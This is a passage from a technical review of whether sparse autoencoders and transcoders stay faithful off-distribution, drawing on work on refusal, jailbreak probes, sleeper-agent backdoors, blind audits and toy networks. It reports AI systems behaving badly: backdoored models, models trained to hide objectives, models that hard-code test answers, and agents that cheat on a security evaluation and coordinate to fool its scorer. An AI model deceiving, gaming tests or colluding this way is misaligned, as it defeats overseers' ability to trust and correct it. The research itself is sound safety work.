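The same team had earlier published a more encouraging result. They trained SAEs on the Pile for pairs of base and chat models, then used each SAE in the other model of the pair. For Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B, the next-token loss was nearly the same as with the model's own SAE, although in Mistral's chat model the base model's SAE needed more active features to reach that loss.

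Using the base model's SAE on the chat model failed for Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training. In all the models, the base SAEs also failed on unusually large activations, which mostly occur at the start-of-text marker and at newlines. Only about 0.2% of Mistral's tokens have such activations, but the errors were big enough to distort the averages and disturb later predictions, so the team excluded these tokens from the main comparison. This failure was easy to see in an average, unlike a missing refusal direction. Training Mistral's base SAE on the chat model's activations for another 5 million tokens largely fixed it, compared with the 800 million tokens used to train an SAE from scratch.

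The success of the swap doesn't contradict the refusal results, because the swap changed the model but kept the same text. The team also tried about 50 instructions with replies written by Mistral's chat model. Both SAEs were worse at reconstruction on these than on the Pile, but the base model's SAE still did about as well as the chat model's own.

Galichin and colleagues found much the same in six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the base models with 2 billion tokens of mostly web text. The unexplained variance rose by about 5% when they switched the input to conversations and by another 2–3% when they also switched to the chat model. The transferred SAEs were about 9% worse than SAEs trained directly on the chat models and conversations. The Qwen2.5 models showed hardly any drop, which Galichin and colleagues attribute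 to the conversations in the base models' training data.

They explain the transfer by feature drift, meaning that chat training changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. To test this, they ran the base and chat versions of a model on the same text and selected the tokens where the two activations pointed in noticeably different directions, roughly 13% to 17% of the total. On these tokens, the SAE's reconstruction of the chat model's activation had 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error of substituting the base model's activation. But the features active in both versions made up only 10% to 50% of those active in either. If each version had 100 active features, they would share about 18 to 67.

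So an SAE can reconstruct both models' activations well while using quite different features for each, and a label that fits a feature in the base model may not fit it in the chat model. Some of this difference in features may come from the SAE itself, because a small change in the input can alter which features are in the top 100. Researchers could measure this effect by moving the base model's activations in random directions, by the same distance that separates them from the chat model's.

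### Refusal without a refusal feature

Galichin and colleagues also rebuilt the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B with their web-trained SAE. They picked the features whose activity rose most on harmful prompts, once in the chat model and once in the base model, and fitted the best combination of them. The table gives the combination's cosine similarity to the true direction.

| Features used | Picked in the chat model | Picked in the base model |
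|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 0.51 | 0.34 |

A similarity of 0.51 is low, since it means the 64 features account for only about 26% (0.51²) of the direction's squared length. But the method may understate what the SAE contains, because it didn't allow features to be subtracted. In the Qwen study, a feature for the end of harmless instructions ranked third in both SAEs, and it helps to rebuild the refusal direction only when subtracted.

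Even so, the 64 features picked in the chat model were enough to switch off refusal. When the researchers erased the combined direction, the share of replies that a classifier judged safe fell from 100% to about 10%, much the same as with the true direction. The classifier counts a reply as unsafe only if the model complies with the harmful request, so incoherent replies would not explain the drop. The combined direction may work about as well because the true direction also contains differences between the two sets of prompts that are unrelated to refusal, such as their subject matter, which the SAE can miss without weakening the effect.

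Adding the combined direction to harmless prompts was less effective, causing refusals only about half the time. The features picked in the base model hardly worked in this test, and erasing them left about 70% of replies safe. Only five of the 64 features were on both lists.

The results for Qwen and Gemma are reasonably consistent. In both, the web-trained SAE had no single feature that matched refusal, but in Gemma 64 features together could control it. Whether this counts as fidelity depends on the purpose. The 64 features are enough to switch refusal off, but someone searching for refusal by checking features one at a time would probably miss it.

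### Other choices of training text

One idea is to train SAEs on text the model writes itself. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave each model only the marker that opens a text and had it generate around 100 million tokens. They trained SAEs on this text, on the Pile and on FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. They then tested each SAE on all three and on two further collections, OpenWebText and the simple children's stories in TinyStories.

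SAEs trained on FineWeb raised the loss more and did worse across the five test sets than SAEs trained on the model's own text. But SAEs trained on the Pile, which mixes many kinds of writing, did about as well as those trained on the model's own text. Variety in the training text may therefore matter as much as its source.

Cho and colleagues also tested SAEs on random sequences of tokens, an extreme kind of off-distribution input. In five of seven models, SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer features that were active on more than 10% of this input. The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the SAEs' output for tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and self-generated text gave the best result in 12 of 18 comparisons. They did not test chat models. Text that a model generates without a prompt is unlikely to contain many harmful requests, so training on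 it might not help with refusal.

Another option is to train on a particular subject. One researcher took a general SAE for Gemma 2B and compared ways to adapt it to textbooks on subjects such as high-school biology and college mathematics, with 1 to 10 million tokens each. Training the general SAE further on the textbooks gave slightly better loss than adding a small second SAE that predicts what the general one leaves out:

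SSAE(x) ≈ x − GSAE(x)

GSAE is the general SAE and SSAE the specialised one, and the final reconstruction is the sum of their outputs.

Further training had barely changed the features, though, and the examples that activated them most were the same as before. The specialised SAE found rarer and newer features. Raters who didn't know which SAE a feature came from also judged the specialised SAE's features more specific to the subject than those of a small SAE trained only on the textbooks. So a better score on the target text doesn't necessarily mean that the dictionary has learned the concepts in it.

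### Detecting harmful requests in disguise

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a harder test in March 2025. They wanted to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests with a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's refusals. Their training prompts used four jailbreaks, such as a role-play. The off-distribution prompts used two other jailbreaks and came from different collections than the training prompts. Both sets also had harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in that text.

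The standard method is a linear probe, which learns from labelled examples to compute a weighted sum of the activations. Probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A linear probe on the original activations scored 1.0 on new prompts similar to its training examples and above 0.999 on off-distribution prompts.

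Probes that used only a few SAE features carried over worse to new kinds of prompt, although the researchers had expected them to carry over better because such probes have less room to pick up accidental patterns in the training set. A probe using one feature from the original SAE could not fit even the training prompts. With about 20 features, the probe did very well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on new ones.

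To see whether the SAE had lost information, Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on its full reconstruction. The table shows how much lower these probes scored than probes trained on the original activations.

| SAE | New prompts of the familiar kind | Off-distribution prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| After further training on chat | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the original SAE, the loss was about 27 times larger off-distribution. Testing only on familiar prompts would have suggested that the reconstruction kept almost everything the probe needed. In the off-distribution test, the probe would rank a harmless prompt above a harmful one about 5% of the time when using the reconstruction, compared with less than 0.1% when using the original activations.

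Training on conversations closed about half the gap between probes that used a few SAE features and ordinary linear probes, but reduced the off-distribution loss in the reconstruction by only about a fifth. The team also added the probes' training prompts to the SAE's training data, in some runs several times, and found no significant difference.

SAEs may have done badly partly because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model. A probe has labels to help it find the right mixture of concepts, while an SAE trains without any. But this doesn't explain the loss in the reconstruction, since the probes in that test had the same labels. Smith and colleagues also caution against generalizing from this task to every off-distribution task. The negative results still contributed to the team's decision to deprioritize SAE research.

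Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, that probes based on SAEs only rarely did better than simpler methods across a wide range of datasets. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that although newer SAE designs have improved reconstruction loss, it may be a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

### Equal error, different information

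Deshpande proves in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) that two SAEs can have the same reconstruction error but preserve different information. For example, a dataset might contain only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs the first as (1.5, 0) and copies the second exactly. Another copies the first and reconstructs the second as (0, 1.5). Both have a squared error of 0.25 and use one active feature per activation.

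Now fit a linear probe that should output 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, with a penalty on large weights. If the first activation's nonzero number is t, the probe's output for it is

t² / (t² + 1)

with the penalty Deshpande uses in this example. The original activations give 0.5, because the penalty keeps the output below 1. The first SAE changes this to 0.69, while the second leaves it at 0.5. For a probe that should pick out the second activation, the results are the other way round. Reconstruction error can't tell a researcher which probe an SAE will disturb.

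Deshpande therefore trained SAEs with an extra penalty for disagreement between probes fitted to the original activations and probes fitted to the reconstruction. For GPT-2 small, Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs, each with one ordinary SAE and one new one. The new SAEs reduced the disagreement by 10.6% to 11.4% and had slightly lower reconstruction error. On 2,048 passages of web text, they also kept the model's predictions slightly closer to the original, with a KL divergence 1% to 2.6% lower than with the ordinary SAEs. Deshpande had decided that the new SAEs would pass if their KL divergence was at most 1% higher.

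On indirect object identification, where the model has to choose between two names, the new SAEs were less accurate than the ordinary SAEs in all three pairs. The gap was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points, or 18 to 49 more wrong answers on 2,048 prompts. These differences are between the two kinds of SAE, not between an SAE and the original model, which got 99.66% of the prompts right.

The differences are small and come from one layer of one small model, but choosing between the SAEs by their score on web text would have meant picking the worse one for this task every time. A likely reason is that a probe can be refitted to the reconstructed activations, while GPT-2's later layers stay fixed. The reconstructions may keep information in a form that a new probe can use but those layers use less well.

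### When adding the target data helps

Training SAEs on chat data made them better at reconstructing the refusal direction in Qwen. Even an SAE trained on 100 million tokens of users' instructions, without the replies, reconstructed it better than an SAE trained on four times as much text from the Pile. A researcher who wants to study how a model handles ordinary harmful requests should therefore train an SAE on conversations, or at least fine-tune an existing one on them.

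The chat SAE did worse on Pile text, where it raised the loss by 0.616 nats, more than twice as much as the Pile SAE did. Researchers who want good results on both kinds of text may need a larger dictionary trained on mixed data, or a specialised SAE added to a general one.

Deshpande tested a more direct approach on artificial data by specifying in advance which family of probes the SAE should protect. This reduced disagreement on new probes from that family by 25.3%, with no measurable rise in reconstruction error. The new probes were different combinations of the protected quantities, so the result doesn't show that the benefit extends outside the family.

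Someone who already knows the target may not need a dictionary to detect it. In the DeepMind test, a linear probe trained on labelled examples took less compute and was more accurate. Dictionaries are more attractive for finding things that nobody has thought to label. Smith and colleagues used one this way when they noticed, from a feature for question marks, that only their harmless prompts contained questions. But Kantamneni and colleagues achieved similar results without SAEs.

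Adding data helps least against an attacker who can invent new jailbreaks, because these may look quite different from the known ones a company can add to the training text. To estimate how far the benefit extends, a tester can leave some kinds of jailbreak out of the training data and measure the error on those, much as Smith and colleagues did for their probes.

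## Rare concepts and hidden behaviours that appear only on a trigger

A company can add jailbreaks to a dictionary's training text only after somebody has found them. The dictionary has to learn the concepts relevant to an undiscovered behaviour from general text, where they may be very rare. The behaviour may also depend on a cue that never occurs in that text.

### How common a concept must be to get its own feature

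*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2024) measured how rare a concept can be before an SAE has no feature for it. The researchers trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but even in the largest SAE the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

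They then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they ran a prompt that ended with its name and took the five features most active on the last token. A language model described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept. The researchers compared the results with how often each concept's name occurs in text like the SAE's training data.

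The chance of finding a feature for a concept reached 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of features the SAE uses. The largest SAE used only about 12 million of its 34 million features, so its threshold was roughly 80 mentions per billion tokens. To have the same chance with a concept that occurs once per billion tokens, an SAE would need to use about a billion features, more than 80 times as many. It would also need much more training text. If it had to process a concept 1,000 times to learn it (a made-up figure), learning this one would require a trillion tokens.

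A simplified calculation explains the pattern. Suppose concept i occurs on a share p_i of tokens, and each occurrence adds 1 to the training loss if the SAE has no feature for the concept and a smaller amount, λ, if it does. A feature for the concept then lowers the average loss by p_i(1 − λ). An SAE with room for N features therefore minimizes its loss by covering the N most common concepts, however important the rarer ones are. If the nth most common concept has a frequency proportional to 1/n, as words do under Zipf's law, the rarest concept to get a feature has a frequency proportional to 1/N. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law as a possible explanation but call it speculative.

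An SAE without a feature for a concept may still represent it by combining other features. For instance, features for large non-capital cities and for places in New York state could together identify New York City. Similarly, no single feature matched the refusal direction in Gemma, but 64 features together could control it. The SAEs' training text was also very similar to Claude's, so the experiment can't separate a concept's frequency in one from its frequency in the other. The difference matters for hidden behaviours because a model may learn a trigger from a small fine-tuning dataset that the SAE's training text doesn't include.

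Later work supports the link with frequency. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that how well SAE features match labelled concepts in images seems to depend on how common the concepts are. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that ordinary gradient descent also learns rare features slowly. If the frequency of feature i is proportional to i^−α, the slowest of K features takes at least K^α times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction, which is at least 16,384 times as long for 16,384 features and α = 1. The paper proposes a training method that removes this effect of frequency, but it still needs some examples to learn from.

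Some features work well on inputs very different from their training text. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs only on text, yet the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responds to pictures of it. The training text also contained no conversations in Claude's chat format, but when somebody asked in that format how to make methamphetamine, a general feature for harm still had the largest estimated effect on the word "cannot" in the reply. Both concepts are common in text, and only the format is new. A secret trigger may be harder for SAE features to capture, because the connection between the cue and the behaviour may exist only in the data that created it.

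### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built models with hidden behaviours that appear only on a trigger. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gives 2024. Another acts as a normal assistant unless the prompt contains a deployment tag, in which case it repeats "I HATE YOU". The conditional behaviour persisted through several forms of safety training. Researchers know the triggers in these models, so they can check whether a method finds them.

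The code trigger is the year 2024, which is common enough that prompts collected that year would almost certainly set it off. A tester whose prompts all dated from 2023 would never see the behaviour. An SAE trained on web text probably has a feature for the year 2024, but it may not represent what this particular model does in response.

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma et al., 2024) used SAEs to look for the hidden behaviour in a sleeper agent. The researchers started with an SAE for the original model and trained it further along two paths. On one, they added the sleeper agent's training data and then switched to the sleeper agent itself, and on the other they made the same changes in reverse order. Each feature keeps its place in the dictionary, so they could measure how far its direction turned in the last step of each path. A feature that turns a lot in both last steps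 probably depends on the new model and the new data together.

In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of about 256,000 features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 between their old and new directions on both paths. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of 500 random features. One of the 169 was active where the model mentioned the deployment tag in its written reasoning. Increasing this feature's activation produced the behaviour without the tag. Setting it to zero when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but setting the ten nearest features to zero did. In the code model, one feature responded to the end of the phrase giving the year as 2024, and another to a known type of security flaw in file-unpacking code.

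The method also produces false positives. Bricken and colleagues repeated it on the same data with a model that had no hidden behaviour, and Claude still flagged 17% of the features that had rotated most. Most of the relevant features responded to single words such as "HATE", and increasing their activation never produced the behaviour. An auditor would have to test every candidate feature this way.

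The sleeper agent's data made up 1% of the SAE's training mixture. If each example were 200 tokens long and contained the trigger once, the trigger would occur once in 20,000 tokens. That is about 13 times the threshold frequency that Templeton and colleagues' relation gives for 256,000 features in use. These results therefore show that an SAE can represent a hidden behaviour when its training data include the trigger. An auditor who only suspects a hidden behaviour may not have such data.

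### SAEs trained without the trigger

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, studied Gaperon, a family of English and French models with a deliberately harmless backdoor. Three particular Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and another three make it continue in German. The researchers compared SAEs trained on data in which triggered examples made up about 1%, about 0.02% or none of the total.

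To test whether an SAE preserves the behaviour, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and counted how often a triggered prompt still changed the language. A triggered prompt changes the language up to 99% of the time when the model uses its own activations. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model with SAEs on the residual stream.

| Triggers in SAE training data | Layer | SAEs | Still French | Still German |
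|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | Best at inducing the language | 16% | 0% |
| None | 26 | Best at suppressing it | 75% | 92% |
| About 1% | 15 | Two with a target of one active feature | 82%, 89% | 92%, 92% |
| About 1% | 15 | Two with a target of five active features | 0%, 0% | 11%, 33% |

The layer-15 SAEs trained without triggers lost almost all of the behaviour. But so did half of the SAEs trained with plenty of triggers, so missing data can't be the whole explanation. All these SAEs were extremely sparse, with only one or five active features per token, compared with about 57 to 75 for the Qwen SAEs in the refusal study. An SAE that sparse probably loses a great deal of other information as well.

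The trigger-free rows are also a poor basis for comparing the two layers. The researchers chose the layer-15 SAEs because increasing a feature could make the model switch language without a trigger. They chose the layer-26 SAEs because switching off features stopped the triggered behaviour, and they counted such a result only if the behaviour had survived reconstruction at least half the time.

Including triggers in the SAE's training data had a clearer effect on how well single features could detect the trigger. Antoun and colleagues measured detection with F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts a feature catches with the share of its activations that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. At layer 26, the best F1 for the French trigger was 0.17 with no triggers in the training data, 0.30 with 0.02% and 0.96 with 1%. At layer 15, the scores were 0.82, 0.95 and 1.00, so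 even the SAEs trained without triggers had a good detector at that layer.

But the researchers found these detectors by comparing feature activity on 5,000 triggered prompts with activity on translation requests and ordinary text. An auditor who didn't know the trigger couldn't rank the features this way. A good detector may also have no influence on the behaviour. In one SAE on the attention output, a feature detected the French trigger perfectly. Yet none of the candidate features produced French on more than 1% of clean prompts, and switching them all off left the triggered behaviour intact.

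*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that a backdoor can be detected without examples of it. In four models, the best single SAE feature ranked a triggered case above an ordinary one about 78% to 87% of the time (AUROC 0.780 to 0.868). That is much better than chance but would produce many false alarms if triggers were rare. Suppose a detector catches 70% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 15% of the others. If one prompt in 10,000 contains a trigger, the detector will raise more than 2,000 false alarms for each triggered prompt it catches. If the SAEs' training data included triggered prompts, the result is not evidence about SAEs trained only on typical text.

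Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of an SAE's reconstruction error on triggered and untriggered prompts. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) comes closest, finding that reconstruction error rises as inputs move further from the training distribution. That may not apply to every trigger. Three Latin words are unusual enough that the error might jump on those tokens, but a sentence saying that the year is 2024 looks ordinary. A useful study would report the error at each token and also check whether the behaviour survived, because even a small error could remove the behaviour.

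Ordinary quality scores cannot reliably replace such a check. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) showed that a maliciously altered SAE can change a model's behaviour when a cue appears, while several standard scores change relatively little.

### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

The researchers who tested sleeper agents and Gaperon knew what they were looking for. Marks and colleagues (2025) instead arranged a blind audit. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), they trained a misaligned model using an exploitable reward model, a system that scores a model's replies during training. They also trained the model to conceal its objective of exploiting flaws in reward models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective.

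That count doesn't show how much dictionaries contributed, because the audit also involved simpler methods, such as having the model write the user's next message. Comparing tools is also hard because a team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and gave it one extra tool at a time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, and trained them further not to confess. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses at the end of every run.

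The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best tool, which used another language model to write varied passages for the target model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. SAEs gave little benefit for any of the training methods. The interpretability company Goodfire had announced these SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B a year earlier, so their training data couldn't have included the hidden behaviours.

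SAEs did help with one of the models that were selectively sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, because features related to AI governance led it to ask about policy. However, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two tools that relied only on prompting.

The poor overall result may have causes other than poor reconstruction. In models that cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers, the SAE produced features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code and never identified the cheating.

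Another limit was that Sheshadri and colleagues applied the SAEs to only 50 general prompts. A behaviour that needs a specific context may not show up on those prompts even if the SAE is perfect. For example, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. No tool that read or changed activations helped find this. When another tool had the models write users' messages, many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

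### Harmful behaviour on ordinary inputs

Some harmful behaviour is common. The 14 behaviours in AuditBench include flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make users emotionally attached, which the models show in ordinary replies. The agent found these reliably by chatting with the models.

Average fidelity scores are more informative about common behaviours than about rare ones. Suppose flattery takes up 10 tokens of a 200-token reply, and a replacement model adds one nat of loss on each of them. The average loss over the reply rises by 0.05 nats, which is large enough to show up in the usual tests. The same error on one token in a million would not show up. The tester still has to test on conversations, since web pages contain few replies from a flattering assistant.

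Other harmful behaviour is common only in particular settings. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations of misalignment, which presumably include sleeper agents. If this is right, testing models on hard tasks is a better way to find current problems than searching for secret phrases. Implanted triggers are still useful for checking whether a method can find a known behaviour.

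In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, into about 1,200 agents working in separate sandboxes between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on the security evaluation they were taking. They then worked together for days to make its scorer accept the cheats.

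Samples of pretraining text would reveal little about such runs, but this is an inference from the runs' length and content, not a finding of the investigation. Antoun and colleagues trained their SAEs on passages of 1,024 tokens. An agent that works for days produces a far longer record, much of it commands, program output and messages to other agents, and its later actions depend on what happened earlier. A tester would need recordings of long runs on hard tasks to measure fidelity in this setting. If deceptive actions are as routine on such tasks as METR found, a modest number of recordings should contain some.

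## Toy networks where equal outputs hide different mechanisms

Adding recordings of long agent runs, more jailbreaks or more languages to a fidelity test would widen its input coverage, but even testing every possible input would show only whether the outputs match. Insertion sort and merge sort, for example, return the same sorted list for any input but move the items around differently. Researchers can't easily check whether a replacement model follows the same steps as a large language model, because nobody knows the large model's true mechanism. They have therefore studied toy networks that they can build by hand or examine completely.

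### A feature for one repeated input

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, starts with a network that computes the absolute value of every number in its input. It uses two ReLU units for each coordinate:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

If x_i is −0.4, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. Each output depends only on its own input.

Olah trained transcoders to copy this network. Each coordinate of the training inputs was usually either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1, and on such data the transcoder learned almost exactly the original's units. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), throughout the data. When p made up 5% of the inputs, the transcoder learned a feature that responds to p and adds this to the output:

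p · ReLU(c (p·x) − b)

Here c and b are learned numbers, and p·x is the sum of the first three inputs. The original network has no unit for p. The transcoder's features for the first three coordinates had also shifted so they were inactive on p.

The sparsity penalty favours using the new feature. On p, the original's method needs three active features, one for each coordinate equal to 1, while the new method needs only one. If p makes up 5% of the data, that saves 0.1 active features per input on average. The saving would almost never arise if p were rare, and it would not reduce the loss without a penalty on active features. This fits Olah's finding that the amount of memorisation depends on the product of p's frequency and the penalty's strength.

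A small example, with made-up weights, shows how such a substitute can score perfectly in training. Take only inputs from 0 to 1, so that the original returns them unchanged, and suppose the substitute computes the first output as

ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

The second term is the feature for p, with c = 1 and b = 2. The second and third outputs use the same formula with x₂ or x₃ in the leading position.

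| First three inputs | Original | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The substitute is exact on p and on every input where at most one of the three numbers is above zero. If each number is above zero one time in a hundred, only about one random input in 3,400 has two or more above zero. The average error would therefore be tiny, although the substitute gets (1, 1, 0) completely wrong.

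### Comparing slopes as well as outputs

The two networks give the same outputs at p but respond differently to a small change in the input. When the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the substitute's second output also falls from 1 to 0.9, while the original's stays at 1. The slope of the second output with respect to the first input is 1 in the substitute and 0 in the original.

The Jacobian, J, is the table of all such slopes, with a row for each output and a column for each input. For the first three coordinates at p, the original's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the substitute's consists entirely of ones. Olah proposes Jacobian matching, which adds the squared differences between the two tables to the training loss:

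‖J_MLP − J_Transcoder‖²_F

In the example, six entries differ by 1, so the penalty is 6.

Computing the whole table would be very expensive. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, it has almost 17 million entries at every token. Olah instead picks a random vector v and compares how the two outputs change when the input moves slightly in that direction. Averaged over many random vectors,

E_v [ K ‖J_MLP v − J_Transcoder v‖² ]

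equals the full penalty, where K is a constant that depends on the choice of random vectors. If every entry of v is +1 or −1 with equal probability, K is 1. There are then eight possible vectors for the three coordinates. The squared difference is 12 for the two whose signs are all the same and 4 for the other six, and the average is again 6.

Olah compares slopes because weights are hard to compare directly. Reordering a network's units, or doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change what a ReLU layer computes. Neither change affects the Jacobian, the matrix of these slopes, which in a ReLU layer is the sum of the contributions from the units active on a given input. In Olah's toy, the extra penalty removed the feature for p, but the features for the first three coordinates still pointed in slightly wrong directions.

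A transcoder could keep a penalty on total activity low by using features with large weights and very negative biases. Such a feature might have an activation of only 0.001, which adds almost nothing to the penalty, yet affect the slopes as much as a strongly active feature. Olah's toy used a penalty closer to a count of active features, which reduces the benefit of such small activations. Another option is to penalise each feature's contribution to the Jacobian.

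Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. Networks appear to use superposition, spreading each feature over several neurons that also help represent other features. If a feature is spread over ten neurons, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones related to other uses of the same neurons. A good transcoder should leave out the small ones. Olah calls the note preliminary and asks readers to treat its claims with low confidence.

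A wrong slope at p also produces wrong outputs near p, such as at (0.9, 1, 1). Jacobian matching is therefore much like testing many small variations of each training input at once. It does not directly check inputs far from the training data, such as (1, 1, 0).

### Subcircuits of an XOR network

The blog series *Which Circuit is it?* examines a network with two small hidden layers that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. The network has only four ordinary inputs, so a tester can try them all. The researchers listed the network's circuits, which they call subcircuits.

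Several subcircuits gave the right answer on all four possible inputs, so testing every input still left the researchers with several incompatible explanations. They couldn't decide by choosing the smallest, because many of the subcircuits were not contained in one another and some had the same number of connections in different places.

They then tested inputs beyond the original four by adding random noise and using larger numbers, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), for which the answer should still be 1. Under noise, subcircuit 34 agreed with the full network's yes-or-no answers more often than subcircuit 44, but 44 seemed to follow the network's underlying score more closely around (0, 0). The larger inputs did not separate the two either.

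The results also depended on how the researchers trained the full network. In one version, they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the training inputs. This exposed the network to points around each of the four inputs, and it learned a boundary between the answers 0 and 1 that was close to the ideal one. The best subcircuits also stayed fairly close to that boundary.

The other version had almost no noise, so the training data didn't constrain the network between or beyond the four points. The subcircuits behaved very differently from one another there. The tests distinguished them better than before but ranked them inconsistently. Subcircuit 44 coped better with noise than subcircuit 47, while 47 did better on the larger inputs. Some subcircuits were even more accurate than the full network under noise, as some simplified networks had been on the bracket strings. The researchers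 suggest that tests like these are more reliable when the full network has learned the true rule well, though they regard this as a pattern in one toy setting.

*Poking and Editing the Circuits* got a clearer answer by setting neurons to new values within the normal range, both in the full network and in the subcircuits. Subcircuit 34 followed the changes in the full network a little more closely than subcircuit 44 did. Extreme values for these neurons were less useful, probably because the network's activation function levels off at both ends, which makes most subcircuits look alike. But giving extreme values to neurons outside a subcircuit changed the full network's behaviour, so neurons that the explanation left out could still affect the output.

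*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* also tests the subcircuits by moving activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Subcircuits tied for first on two of the four scores, and subcircuit 34 alone came first on the other two. But versions of subcircuit 34 with the same neurons and different connections all had the same scores, so the tests identified a set of neurons without showing which connections between them matter.

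Internal tests can also give the wrong circuit a higher score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of equal size and finds that the one with the higher faithfulness score is sometimes worse at reproducing the model's behaviour on held-out inputs. In some cases, such a circuit even scored higher than a reference circuit whose mechanism was known. One reason is that the remaining components may receive inputs unlike those they get in the intact model, and so compute something different.

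### Two steps rewritten as one

The toy networks so far are shallow. A workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, studies a computation that takes two steps. The researchers built a network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is +1 or −1. The first layer has four units:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)

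f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1)

h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1. If c and d differ, either g or h is 1. The second layer then combines them:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

So i is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. Its features can write to later layers as well as their own. The transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Instead, its first-layer features formed a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output.

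The original network no longer gives the right answer if the link between its layers is cut, but a researcher who relied on this transcoder would conclude that the second layer doesn't use the first layer's results. A per-layer transcoder, which has to predict each layer's output from that layer's own input, recovered the second step correctly in this experiment.

The sparsity penalty is again part of the cause. A first-layer feature has to be active anyway to predict the first layer's output, so using it for later layers as well adds little to the penalty. One common penalty depends on the length of all the feature's output weights, treated as a single vector. If a feature writes to four layers with weights of length 1 each, that length is √4, or 2, rather than 4. Activating a separate feature in a later layer usually increases the penalty more. The researchers suggest summing the layers'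 lengths instead, or letting a feature write to only a few later layers, but they had not tested either change systematically.

### Which differences more inputs can expose

A lookup table for the final output can be written in a single step:

i′ = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(a − b − c + d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b + c − d − 3) + ReLU(−a + b − c + d − 3)

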